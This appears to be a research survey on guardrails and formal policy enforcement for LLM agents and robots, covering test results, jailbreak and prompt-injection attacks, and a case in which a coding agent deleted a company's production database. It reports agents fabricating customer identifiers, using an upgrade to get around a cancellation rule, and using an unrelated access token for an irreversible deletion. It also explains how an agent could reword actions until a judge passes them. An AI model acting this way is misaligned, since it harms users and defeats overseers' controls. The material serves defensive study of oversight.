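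One gate that runs throughout the task could check the plan at the start, the room before each visit and the distance to obstacles many times a second, because under the paper's definitions the information available at each stage includes everything from the stages before. The argument therefore does not show that the robot needs three components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a gate "implicitly" contains the three layers. If so, the claim that three layers are needed can hardly be false, but it is now a claim about when checks must happen. They also say that they do not consider certification in a single layer logically impossible.

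For exact rules, Schneider had already shown that several monitors running together enforce the same rules as a single monitor that rejects whatever any of them would reject. The reasons for separating them are practical. Each check can sit where the information it needs is available, and a fault in one component affects fewer rules. Bensalem and colleagues add that engineers can measure and audit separate layers one at a time. A single program that records three separate verdicts would offer some of this advantage too.

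The order of the layers also suits some agents better than others. Bensalem and colleagues require the first layer to settle what the agent is authorised to do before it observes anything. Ray's revocation rule cannot follow this order, because the user may revoke access after the tenth email. Many software agents also have no complete plan to approve, since the model chooses each action after reading the previous result, so authorisation has to be checked at every action. The scheme has three layers because it was made for a robot, and LLM agents in general don't need all three. An assistant that only sends email and transfers money, for example, has no physical movements to control.

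Layers that guard against different dangers do not back each other up in the way that two judges of the same rule do. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for their three layers. The robot is safe only if all three succeed, and without knowing how the failures are related, one can guarantee only

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

If an engineer replaces the third layer with a proven controller and every assumption of the proof holds, that layer's success rate rises to 100% and the guaranteed figure rises to 85%. The remaining 15% comes from the checks on the plan and the conditions. Part of that could also disappear if code can test the conditions exactly, for instance against a reliable list of closed rooms, but a judge would still have to decide whether a plan does what the caregiver meant.

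## Whether written rules describe the harm they are meant to prevent

A safety check can apply every rule correctly and still allow a harmful action that no rule covers. This problem is hard to avoid for robots because whether an action is harmful often depends on the circumstances. Fetching a hammer is ordinary on a building site but dangerous if the person asking for it wants to hurt someone. An engineer can't list every object in every building in advance, and a rule such as "do not harm anyone" is too vague for a program to evaluate.

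*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a designer states a few general rules and a language model converts them into exact constraints for the robot's current surroundings. Ordinary code then checks each plan against those constraints.

### From a general rule to a constraint

RoboGuard works alongside an LLM that reads the user's requests and plans the robot's actions. A separate LLM writes the constraints. It never receives the user's messages, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule. Its input consists of the general rules, a list of the robot's commands, and a map of regions, the routes between them and the objects in each one. If the map contains a construction area, "avoid hazardous areas" can become

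G(¬goto(construction_area)).

The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the plan may never include the command to go to the construction area.

The code converts the constraints into an automaton and feeds it the plan one action at a time. For this constraint, the automaton starts in the state "satisfied" and moves permanently to "broken" if it reads goto(construction_area). The plan passes if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Otherwise, the code discards the plan and returns the safety constraints for the robot to follow instead.

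The rule-writer's instructions also suggest a constraint to keep the robot from blocking a region such as an emergency exit:

G(goto(exit) → F(¬goto(exit))).

F means "at some point from now on", so after going to the exit, the robot must eventually do something else. A gate that checks one action at a time could not enforce this on an endless run. RoboGuard can check it because its automaton processes a complete, finite plan and rejects any plan that ends with going to the exit.

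Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this step produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. They add that safety therefore depends on how well the inferred specification matches what the designer means by safety in that setting.

A plan can satisfy the exit constraint and still leave the robot standing in the doorway. For example, a plan that sends the robot to the exit and then has it report to the user passes, because reporting is a different action from going to the exit. The construction-area constraint has a similar gap, because the robot has a separate command for inspecting an object that also drives it to the object. The model may well write better constraints than these in practice, but the theorem holds regardless of how good the constraints are.

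### What went wrong in the tests

The RoboGuard tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and driving into a person. They used ten wordings of each request in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o handled both planning and rule-writing. The designer's rules were to respect privacy, avoid harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas.

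With the strongest attack prepared against the planner alone, the robot accepted unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also read the map and the constraints, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%, or about 11 of 210 trials. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, but a sample that small is still compatible with a failure rate of about 8%.

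The code enforces the constraints correctly, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints. Some of the difficult cases involved the order of events. Others required the model to recognise a less obvious danger, such as the use of a hammer as a weapon. RoboGuard permits any action that no constraint forbids, including dangerous ones the model overlooked.

Another experiment changed only how the model wrote the rules. In simulated office buildings, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing the rules, and 12.8% when it wrote them directly. Making its output more random raised the 12.8% to 25.7%. The theorem applied to every version, although the worst let through six times as many unsafe plans as the best.

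A model newer than GPT-4o would probably overlook fewer dangers, but someone would still have to choose general rules suited to the setting. For a simulated disaster, for example, the team dropped the privacy rule because the robot had to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing rescuers.

### When the description of the scene is wrong

Constraints refer to the map, so the map must also be accurate. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, the rule-writer added a constraint that stopped the collision. If the vision system had labelled the person as a coat stand, the rule-writer might never have added it. Keeping the user's messages away from the rule-writer does not prevent this kind of error.

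*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, CORE, that works without a prepared map. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, processes images from the robot's camera and names areas to avoid, such as the space around a wet-floor sign. A second network finds these areas in the image, and control code keeps the robot out of them. The team ran the same control code with rules from several sources.

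| Source of the rules | Unsafe tasks stopped | Safe tasks completed | Failures from wrong rules | Failures from misplaced areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, who supplied the correct rules | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 1 |
| A vision-language model, during the run | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 2 | 1 |
| A language model, before the run | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 26 | 1 |

The control code caused none of the failures. The model that wrote its rules in advance had to rely on generic hazards, such as warning signs, so it missed restrictions specific to the scene, such as a line of traffic cones across an aisle. This is fairly good evidence that rules for an unfamiliar place have to take that place into account, though the 30 unsafe trials covered only six tasks, each repeated five times.

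Writing rules during the run adds a delay. The vision-language model took about four seconds per image, and in the two failures caused by wrong rules, it identified the danger too late. On a real robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. One failure came from an overly strict rule, and the other three came from areas or objects that the system had located or identified incorrectly.

CORE's guarantee therefore allows for perception errors. It limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe area to δ. Part of δ covers scenes in which the model cannot detect the danger at all, and the rest covers dangers it sometimes misses. If each observation independently had an 85% chance of detecting an unsafe area, three observations would miss only about 0.3% of such areas. But the model's mistakes tend to repeat on similar inputs, so CORE uses a more cautious detection rate. If that rate is right, CORE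 guarantees that 90% of journeys are safe. The 28 successes in 30 are consistent with this guarantee, but also with a true success rate of 80%.

Rules for software agents also depend on accurate descriptions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, with a rule that blocks an email to an outsider if it carries sensitive data and untrusted text influenced it. The rule language treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so if nobody has labelled the company's merger plans as sensitive, the email can go out. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make accurate facts a condition of their guarantee. Under this rule, recording a false link between two events can only cause extra blocking, so it is safer than omitting a real link, which can hide a leak.

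### From a medical policy to Cedar

Many organisations already have written rules, so a model may only need to translate them into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tested this on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up patients' records, enters observations and orders treatment. One model translated a written policy into Cedar, the language used by Amazon's gate on tool calls. A program then checked the translation for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply, and another model judged whether it matched the written policy.

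Hong, She and colleagues (2026) produced the prose policy in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* for a benchmark that lacked one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of its 88 rules. The other 38 remained after sampling and merging 5,138 candidate requirements from an automated hazard analysis. Even a perfect translation of the policy would therefore cover only some of the hazards. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that no medical expert took part and that the policy may not reflect what a hospital would require.

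Mondl and colleagues conclude that their Cedar rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 rules Hong's team coded by hand. Their evidence is that, among recorded runs that already satisfied the hand-coded rules, the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 in which a user tried to cause a violation.

A high block rate is weak evidence of coverage, because a gate that blocked everything would score 100%. Among runs in which the agent tried to change a record, Cedar blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs and all 32 adversarial runs, so it hardly distinguished between them. Many of these blocks may be correct, because the prose policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before every change, and the rules for this applied most often. But the researchers count each block as a violation without checking it against the prose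 policy.

Coverage is easier to judge by going through the rules. Palumbo and colleagues recommend two comparisons:

- coverage: every relevant requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule
- faithfulness: the prose justifies every formal rule.

In their appendix, Mondl and colleagues label 19 of their 39 blocking rules as coming from the prose. A model transcribed the other 20 from the code of Hong's medical-record tools. The 19 rules are not directly comparable with Hong's 23, since one requirement may need several rules, but they do not support the claim of much wider coverage.

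The appendix also lists what the translation leaves out. It has no rules for four of the policy's eight sections, which cover matters such as how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning and refuses misuse. Other omissions include "do not assist with re-identification" of patients and the ban on filling in missing details. All of these concern the meaning of text, so they would need a judge. The Cedar policy begins with a rule that permits everything, so whatever the translation omits is allowed.

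One rule transcribed from the tool code contradicts the prose policy, which forbids marking an order as urgent ("stat") unless the user asks for urgency. The rule requires any stated priority to be "stat". A doctor who orders a routine test and marks it as routine is therefore blocked, and so is an agent that marks it "stat" to satisfy the rule.

### What a proof about a policy covers

Cedar's analysis would not report these two priority rules as a contradiction, because some orders satisfy both, including urgent ones that the user requested. Someone has to compare the rules with the prose to find the mistake. Formal analysis can only prove things about a policy's formal text. No program can prove that this text agrees with the prose, because prose does not define exactly which actions it permits.

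Proofs can still cover the steps after the rules are formalized. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's work as it proceeds. One model writes a formal specification from the prose rules, then a checking program with a proof, in the language Lean, that the program matches the specification. A person must confirm that the specification matches the prose and that its rules do not conflict, but the specification is often shorter and easier to read than the checking program.

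Checking that a rule compiles does not show that it describes the intended harm. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a model translated all 607 policies in a set into rules that compiled. To check whether the rules were correct, two models cross-checked all of them and people reviewed a random sample of 100. Even if people found no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 18 of the 607 policies.

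The data a rule checks can also differ from what the policy describes. One of the medical rules blocks a prescription unless the user has confirmed a review of the patient's allergies. Cedar does not interpret the conversation, so another program records a confirmation when a user's message matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". A doctor who writes "I haven't checked" might match the pattern by accident. The Cedar rule would then work as written, but the prescription would go through without the review.

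Written rules are often too vague to translate into deterministic checks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 85% state no requirement precise enough to verify. In one benchmark, the agent should refuse to discuss whether a sales lead is qualified but should answer a nearly identical question, so no single rule fits both answers. A developer can replace a vague requirement with an exact one, for example by allowing compensation only after the customer types the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but it denies compensation to a customer who only writes "I want my money back".

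### Rules by people, by models and by both

Rules written by hand can still fail to match what their writers intended. In an example discussed earlier, a refund policy in prose allowed one refund per order, while the Cedar code beside it allowed any number of refunds below $500. People may also lack the time or knowledge to write every rule. Of the 57 medical rules that applied to the agent's behaviour, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 34, but they left out ten of those because they did not know details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

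A model can supply such details quickly, but someone then has to find its mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system meant to make this review manageable. For each sentence about who may do what in a hospital, a university or a conference, a model fills in a fixed template, and ordinary code compiles the templates into a policy. The system then converts each rule back into English and has a model check whether the original sentence states it.

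The researchers judged the results faithful for 95.7% of 714 sentences, which left 31 errors. The check sent about 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person, and these included 26 of the errors. Five errors would remain even if the reviewer corrected all 26. Checks on the policy's structure were much less useful, catching only 11 of 120 errors that researchers introduced by replacing a resource with a broader one, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identifier.

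At a rate of 31 errors in 714 sentences, a policy of 88 sentences would have a 98% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. After the review, the chance would be about 46%. The true risk may be higher, because Habib and colleagues count an overly general name as a minor problem, but such a name can expose too much data when used in access control. Only 77.0% of results had no problem.

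A correct translation can also lose part of its meaning in the enforcement program. If students may register only until registration closes, the program must check whether it has closed. The program tested could not check such conditions, so the first version of the policy granted these permissions at all times, which gave too much access for 98 of 715 permissions. A stricter version denied those 98 and left the conditions to the application. The program handled all 390 test requests exactly as each version required, although the two versions required different answers for 23 of them.

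These results favour a model with human review over a model alone, at least for short sentences about access. They include no comparison with people writing the rules from scratch. People would also disagree to some extent, since two annotators working on the same sentences did not always agree even on whether a rule was, for example, a permission or a duty.

### How a rule-writer can weaken the guarantee

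A learned rule-writer does the least damage when it can only add prohibitions. Let A be the actions that a fixed, reviewed policy permits, and M the actions that the model's rules permit. If an action needs permission from both, the gate allows only

A ∩ M ⊆ A.

In both FORGE and Cedar, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that permits it, so the fixed policy still holds whatever the model writes. The shop could keep its refund cap in a fixed policy and let a model add prohibitions when a new kind of fraud appears. A bad addition could block honest customers but could not raise the cap. In a vehicle that cannot simply stop, the fallback controller should be exempt from the added rules, since a mistaken prohibition might block its only safe manoeuvre.

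If the model writes the whole policy before deployment, people can read the policy, test it and prevent further changes. The guarantee is then narrower, because the gate enforces exactly the text they approved, which may not match the prose they started from.

When a model rewrites the policy during operation, nobody can review each version before it takes effect. RoboGuard's theorem then guarantees only that the robot follows the latest constraints, and any claim about harm must depend on how often the model and the map are wrong. The designer could restore an exact guarantee against some dangers by adding fixed constraints that the model cannot remove, such as a list of rooms the robot may never enter. That guarantee would still depend on the robot correctly identifying which room it is in.

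If an attacker can control what the rule-writer writes, the guarantee is lost completely. Suppose the shop lets a model update its refund rules after reading customers' emails. One email could cause the model to raise the cap, and the gate would then approve a fraudulent refund because it complies with the new rule. Keeping untrusted text away from the rule-writer prevents this direct attack, but the rule-writer still needs information about its surroundings. If it reads signs in a robot's camera images, anyone who can put up a sign can try to influence the rules.

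## What refusals cost and how the model responds to them

An agent can complete few of its tasks even when a gate enforces a correct rule perfectly. When the gate blocks a tool call, the harness usually gives the model a refusal message in place of the tool's result, and the model's next output depends on that message. The agent may stop, repeat the request, repair it, or find another permitted way to get the same result.

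Tests with simulated airlines have produced several of these responses. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to change a booking before identifying the customer. The refusal message included the missing step, and the agent asked for a passport number and completed the task. In one task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent repeatedly received the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

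*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline allows cancellations in business class. The agent had the airline's written policy but no gate, and the paper treats the upgrade as an improper workaround. But the paper's formal rules would probably also allow the cancellation, since they check whether a booking is in business class but not when it was upgraded.

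### Why tests without the gate can mislead

Ray proves with a small example that recording an agent without a gate, then counting the actions the gate would have blocked, can give a wrong prediction of the gate's effect.

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each run for two steps. A judge gives every action the same score, so it cannot distinguish violations from permitted actions. In both systems, the first action is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always permitted. If the gate blocks the first action, A's second action is still permitted, but B's is a violation with probability p.

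Without a gate, every first action goes through, so recordings of A and B look exactly alike, and the judge's error rates are the same on both. Now suppose that no violation may ever get through. The judge's scores don't help, so the gate has to block every first action. In A it can then allow the second, but in B it has to block that too. The average number of permitted actions it blocks is

A: 1 − q

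B: (1 − q) + (1 − p).

With q = 10% and p = 50%, this gives 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B. The difference depends entirely on what the agent does after a refusal, so no analysis of the ungated recordings could reveal it.

A gate can also block fewer permitted proposals at the same risk of a violation if it keeps a record of its own refusals. In another of Ray's examples, a blocked agent makes a second proposal, which gets the same score whatever the first one scored. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, but only 2% of the time if the first scored low. To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks 0.55 permitted proposals per episode on average. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

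### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues introduced the term "verifier tax" for the extra work that checking causes. They tested two small open models on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. In one version, the agent's tool calls ran unchecked. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked every call against the written policy. A rejected call went back to the agent with a criticism. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call ran anyway.

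| Model and setting | Tasks completed, unchecked | Tasks completed, checked | Completed without a violation, unchecked | Completed without a violation, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues take their figures from this study, in which the checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions but the agents completed few tasks safely. The unchecked agents also almost never completed a task without a violation, and blocking hardly changed overall success. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, as the checked version used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, some of them for planning. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

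Most violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. In one episode, when a customer didn't want to give personal details, the agent tried the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the shop's tool accepted them. GPT-OSS-20B made up an identifier in about nine out of ten shop episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the verifier intercepted 94% of the model's forbidden calls in the shop. The rule that lets a call through after three rejections cannot explain the discrepancy, because it applied in only 28 of 1,980 checked episodes. The verifier probably did not classify most made-up identifiers as violations. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code instead to check whether each identifier in a call appeared in an earlier tool result.

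Agents succeeded only slightly less often in episodes with refusals alone than in episodes with no refusals or tool errors, completing 18.7% rather than 21.3%. They completed 13.1% of episodes with tool errors only and 7.7% of those with both. Harder tasks probably produce more refusals and more errors, so the refusals did not necessarily cause the small drop from 21.3% to 18.7%.

### A strict judge in a live test

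Ray found a much larger drop in success. Ray attacked a small open model with AgentDojo's planted instructions in 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and dropped every call that scored above a threshold.

| Simulated setting | Episodes | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed, without and with the gate |
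|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 144 | 91% | 12 and 0 | 38.2% and 37.5% |
| Chat group | 105 | 60% | 25 and 3 | 21.9% and 16.2% |
| Travel agency | 140 | 62% | 8 and 1 | 10.7% and 6.4% |
| Office | 560 | 85% | 0 and 0 | 26.4% and 16.3% |
| All | 949 | 78% | 45 and 4 | 25.4% and 18.0% |

The gate prevented most attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks with it. About 57 of these were office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the gate. On the bank tasks, the gate blocked 91% of calls, but task success barely changed. The share of calls a gate blocks is therefore a poor guide to how many fewer tasks the agent will complete.

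The other gate used a judge with 7 billion parameters and a higher threshold. It blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ray then repeated 389 episodes from the three settings where attacks had worked and compared each episode with and without a gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray attributes the new attacks to the gate, since blocking one action can redirect the agent toward a different harmful one. Some of them may be random variation, because the number of successful attacks on the ungated agent in these settings also changed between runs, from 45 to 38.

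Static tests were again a poor guide to live performance. Gemma-2-9B, the judge against which Ray compared all the others in those tests, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds in a live test. At its strictest threshold in the bank, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and task success dropped from 41% to 33%.

The gates in Ray's tests and the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study were all learned judges. The results are evidence that such judges often block permitted actions, but they don't establish that fixed rules do so as often.

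### When blocking raises success

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested fixed rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. After a forbidden cancellation, the agent receives a normal confirmation even though the database is now wrong. About 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures were silent errors of this kind. Blocking the forbidden call keeps the database correct and gives the agent a chance to do the right thing.

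The researchers wrote four gates in ordinary code, covering cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives a structured reason. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A replication with fifteen new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

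Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the gate checks the booking in the database rather than relying on what the customer says. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has replicated that result and the gain could be close to zero.

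The researchers compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. A badly encoded fixed rule can therefore produce as many false blocks as a poor judge. In a trial with five gates, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered success.

Gates also help only if they block forbidden requests that would otherwise go through. In the benchmark's shop, the tools already reject many of these requests. With a set of gates added there, successes fell from 40 to 37 in 64 attempts. That difference is within the range of chance, and a bug that blocked corrected requests explains much of it.

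The airline result is good evidence that blocking can help, but it covers one domain, and the researchers wrote the gates for the same 50 tasks they tested them on. They also did not try repeating the four rules prominently in the prompt. Repeating the rules would not help against a customer who lies, but it might prevent some of the other errors.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

In these systems, the gate acts after the model finishes writing a call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which acts while the model is still writing. It enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before looking up an order".

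Suppose the model starts by writing a call that looks up an order. Before the call can run, Agent-C adds it to the trace and asks a logic solver whether the result is compatible with the rules:

trace so far + proposed call + rules: is there any continuation that satisfies them all?

Agent-C rejects the call because nobody has identified the customer. With an open-weight model, Agent-C deletes the text back to the name of the tool and has the model write a different call, with a penalty on repeating the same one. The model may then write a call that looks up the customer's email address instead. With a commercial model, whose token probabilities are not fully available, Agent-C must discard the call and request another. In either case, the model receives an error message only if it fails a set number of times.

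The question about continuations also lets Agent-C handle some rules about the future. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C allows the model to open a file because the model can still close it later. If the model ends the session with the file open, Agent-C can only record an error, and its proof of compliance does not cover such sessions. This is the usual limit on enforcing rules that are not safety properties.

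Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, and on 34 more in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. They compared it with an unrestricted agent, with AgentSpec, whose rules are also ordinary code, and with DynaGuard, a learned judge. Agent-C had no violations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, the shares rose from 83.7% to 100% and from 66.1% to 70.6%.

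These gains are small compared with the number of violations prevented. About 23% of Sonnet's unrestricted runs broke a rule, but enforcement raised success by only 3.4 points, so most of those runs probably still failed. Sometimes stopping is the correct result. In one adversarial task, a user demands a refund to a PayPal account although the order was paid for by credit card. The unrestricted Sonnet tried to send the refund to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

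### Verifying a plan before the first action

By the time a gate refuses an action, the agent may already have made the task impossible to finish. Soteria, developed by He and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by checking a whole plan before any tool runs.

For each benchmark, an LLM first drafts formal rules from the written policy, and people correct them, which took a few hours per benchmark. When a task arrives, the model writes a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions, using ready-made parts for common procedures such as refunds. A program then tries to prove three things about the plan:

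- every call meets the requirements of its tool
- the plan cannot get stuck halfway
- every path through the plan obeys the policy.

If the plan for a cancellation checks how old the booking is but not whether the customer has already taken one of the flights, the proof fails. The model then receives a description of the problem and up to eight chances to repair the plan. With the ready-made parts, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini eventually passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

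The agent can depart from the plan, so a monitor still checks every call while the task runs. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the refusal message includes the missing check and an instruction to run it first. The agent's input also includes the remaining steps of the plan. Because the proof covers whole paths, the plan can include duties that a gate cannot enforce by blocking, such as reading a file back after writing it.

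He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. They compared Soteria with AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails (a learned judge), a system of runtime contracts, and an agent with no guardrail. Soteria had no violations, and its average success (completing a task without a violation) was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Completed with no guardrail, violations included | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, best other guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
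|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop, 114 tasks | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and terminal, 43 tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Enforcement still lowered the completion rate on the file and terminal tasks, from 30.2% for the unguarded agent to 18.6% for Soteria. Someone who considers the rule violations minor, such as writing a file without first listing its folder, might prefer the unguarded agent.

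In the shop, much of the gain seems to come from the plan. Without a guardrail, Opus often gathered all the information and then handed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that named the change and its arguments, it made the change every time. A gate alone could not have prevented the handoffs, because the agent was not proposing anything forbidden.

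The headline result of zero violations is largely guaranteed by the design, because the monitor enforces the same 98 formal rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. They corrected some of these rules and added others while auditing the results. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three chances to repair a plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Planning is expensive in conversations because the model makes a new plan after each customer message. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80 instead of $0.32. Soteria was cheaper on the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, at $0.43 instead of $0.97.

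### What separates the gains from the losses

The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. In τ²-bench, a forbidden change usually makes the task fail, and the tests of Agent-C and Soteria count only completions that follow the policy, so a gate can turn a failure into a success. Ray's tests measure task success separately from attack success, so stopping an attack adds little to the task score, while any false block can reduce it.

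Kamath and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence that a learned judge can stop an agent from completing tasks that it would complete under exact rules. They ran several guardrails with the same model, Qwen3-32B, on the same shop tasks, using the same kind of error message. The unrestricted agent completed 25.5% of the tasks within the policy. The learned judge reduced this to 9.6%, while AgentSpec's fixed rules raised it to 37.4% and Agent-C raised it to 53.3%.

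But exact rules don't always help. In shop tests by He and colleagues, AgentSpec lowered the success rate of all four models, slightly for some and clearly for others. Opus fell from 46.5% to 37.7%. The shop's tools already enforce many of the rules, so AgentSpec may have had few silent errors to prevent.

The evidence for checking early is weaker. Agent-C did better than AgentSpec, but the two also differ in which rules they can express, so timing may not be the reason. He et al. added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plan raised success from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. The ready-made parts added 4 and 6 points, respectively. Adding the monitor, which blocks forbidden calls during the run, then raised success from 50% to 60% and from 38% to 62%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the monitor, but the agent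 already had a verified plan to return to, and the tests did not include the monitor without a plan.

A refusal that explains what is allowed probably helps too, but nobody has measured how much it helps in these systems. *Reason Less, Verify More* acknowledges that part of its gain may come from the reasons its gates return. Running the same gates with only "request denied" as the reply would test this. An explanation is not always enough, since the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study returned reasons and the small models still rarely recovered. In the episodes with three rejections in a row, the verifier returned the same reason each time.

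The risk of explaining a refusal depends on the kind of gate. If the shop's gate reports that an order has already had its one refund, that information doesn't help a manipulated agent break the rule. But if a judge reports that an email sounded too much like a leak, the agent can reword the email until a version passes. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or by having the judge consider its earlier refusals, as in Ray's example.

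## Whether every action passes through a sound check

A proof about a gate covers only the actions that reach it. Let G be the set of actions that pass through the gate and A the set of all actions the agent can take. If the gate is sound, every action in G obeys the policy. To conclude the same about A, an engineer also needs

A ⊆ G,

which is complete mediation. Studying the gate's code cannot establish this, because it depends on what else the agent can reach, such as passwords, network connections and other programs. The guarantee also depends on the rest of the trusted base, including the data the gate reads and the program that carries out an approved call.

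### The deletion of a production database

PocketOS sells reservation management software to car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers relied on. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

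The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers keep separate from the live system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in the account. The agent sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the production data, in nine seconds.

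TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the customer's backups were on the same volume, so they were lost too. Crane went back to a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

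### Which checks would have prevented the loss

Railway's server checked the request only for a valid token. Its dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could undo it, while its API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes at once. A Railway employee explains this difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, which is about another customer's volume deleted on 13 April. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the delay now also applies to deletions through the API.

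| Check | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | No. The agent had instructions against destructive commands |
| Having to type the volume's name | Probably not. An agent can supply a name as easily as a person can |
| A token limited to one environment | Only if that environment was staging |
| A token limited to managing domains | Yes. The server would have refused the deletion |
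| A network rule that lets the agent reach only a gateway | Yes, unless the gateway allowed the deletion |
| Approval by a person through a separate channel | Yes, if the person noticed what the request would delete |
| A 48-hour delay on the server | It would not have stopped the call, but PocketOS could have undone it |

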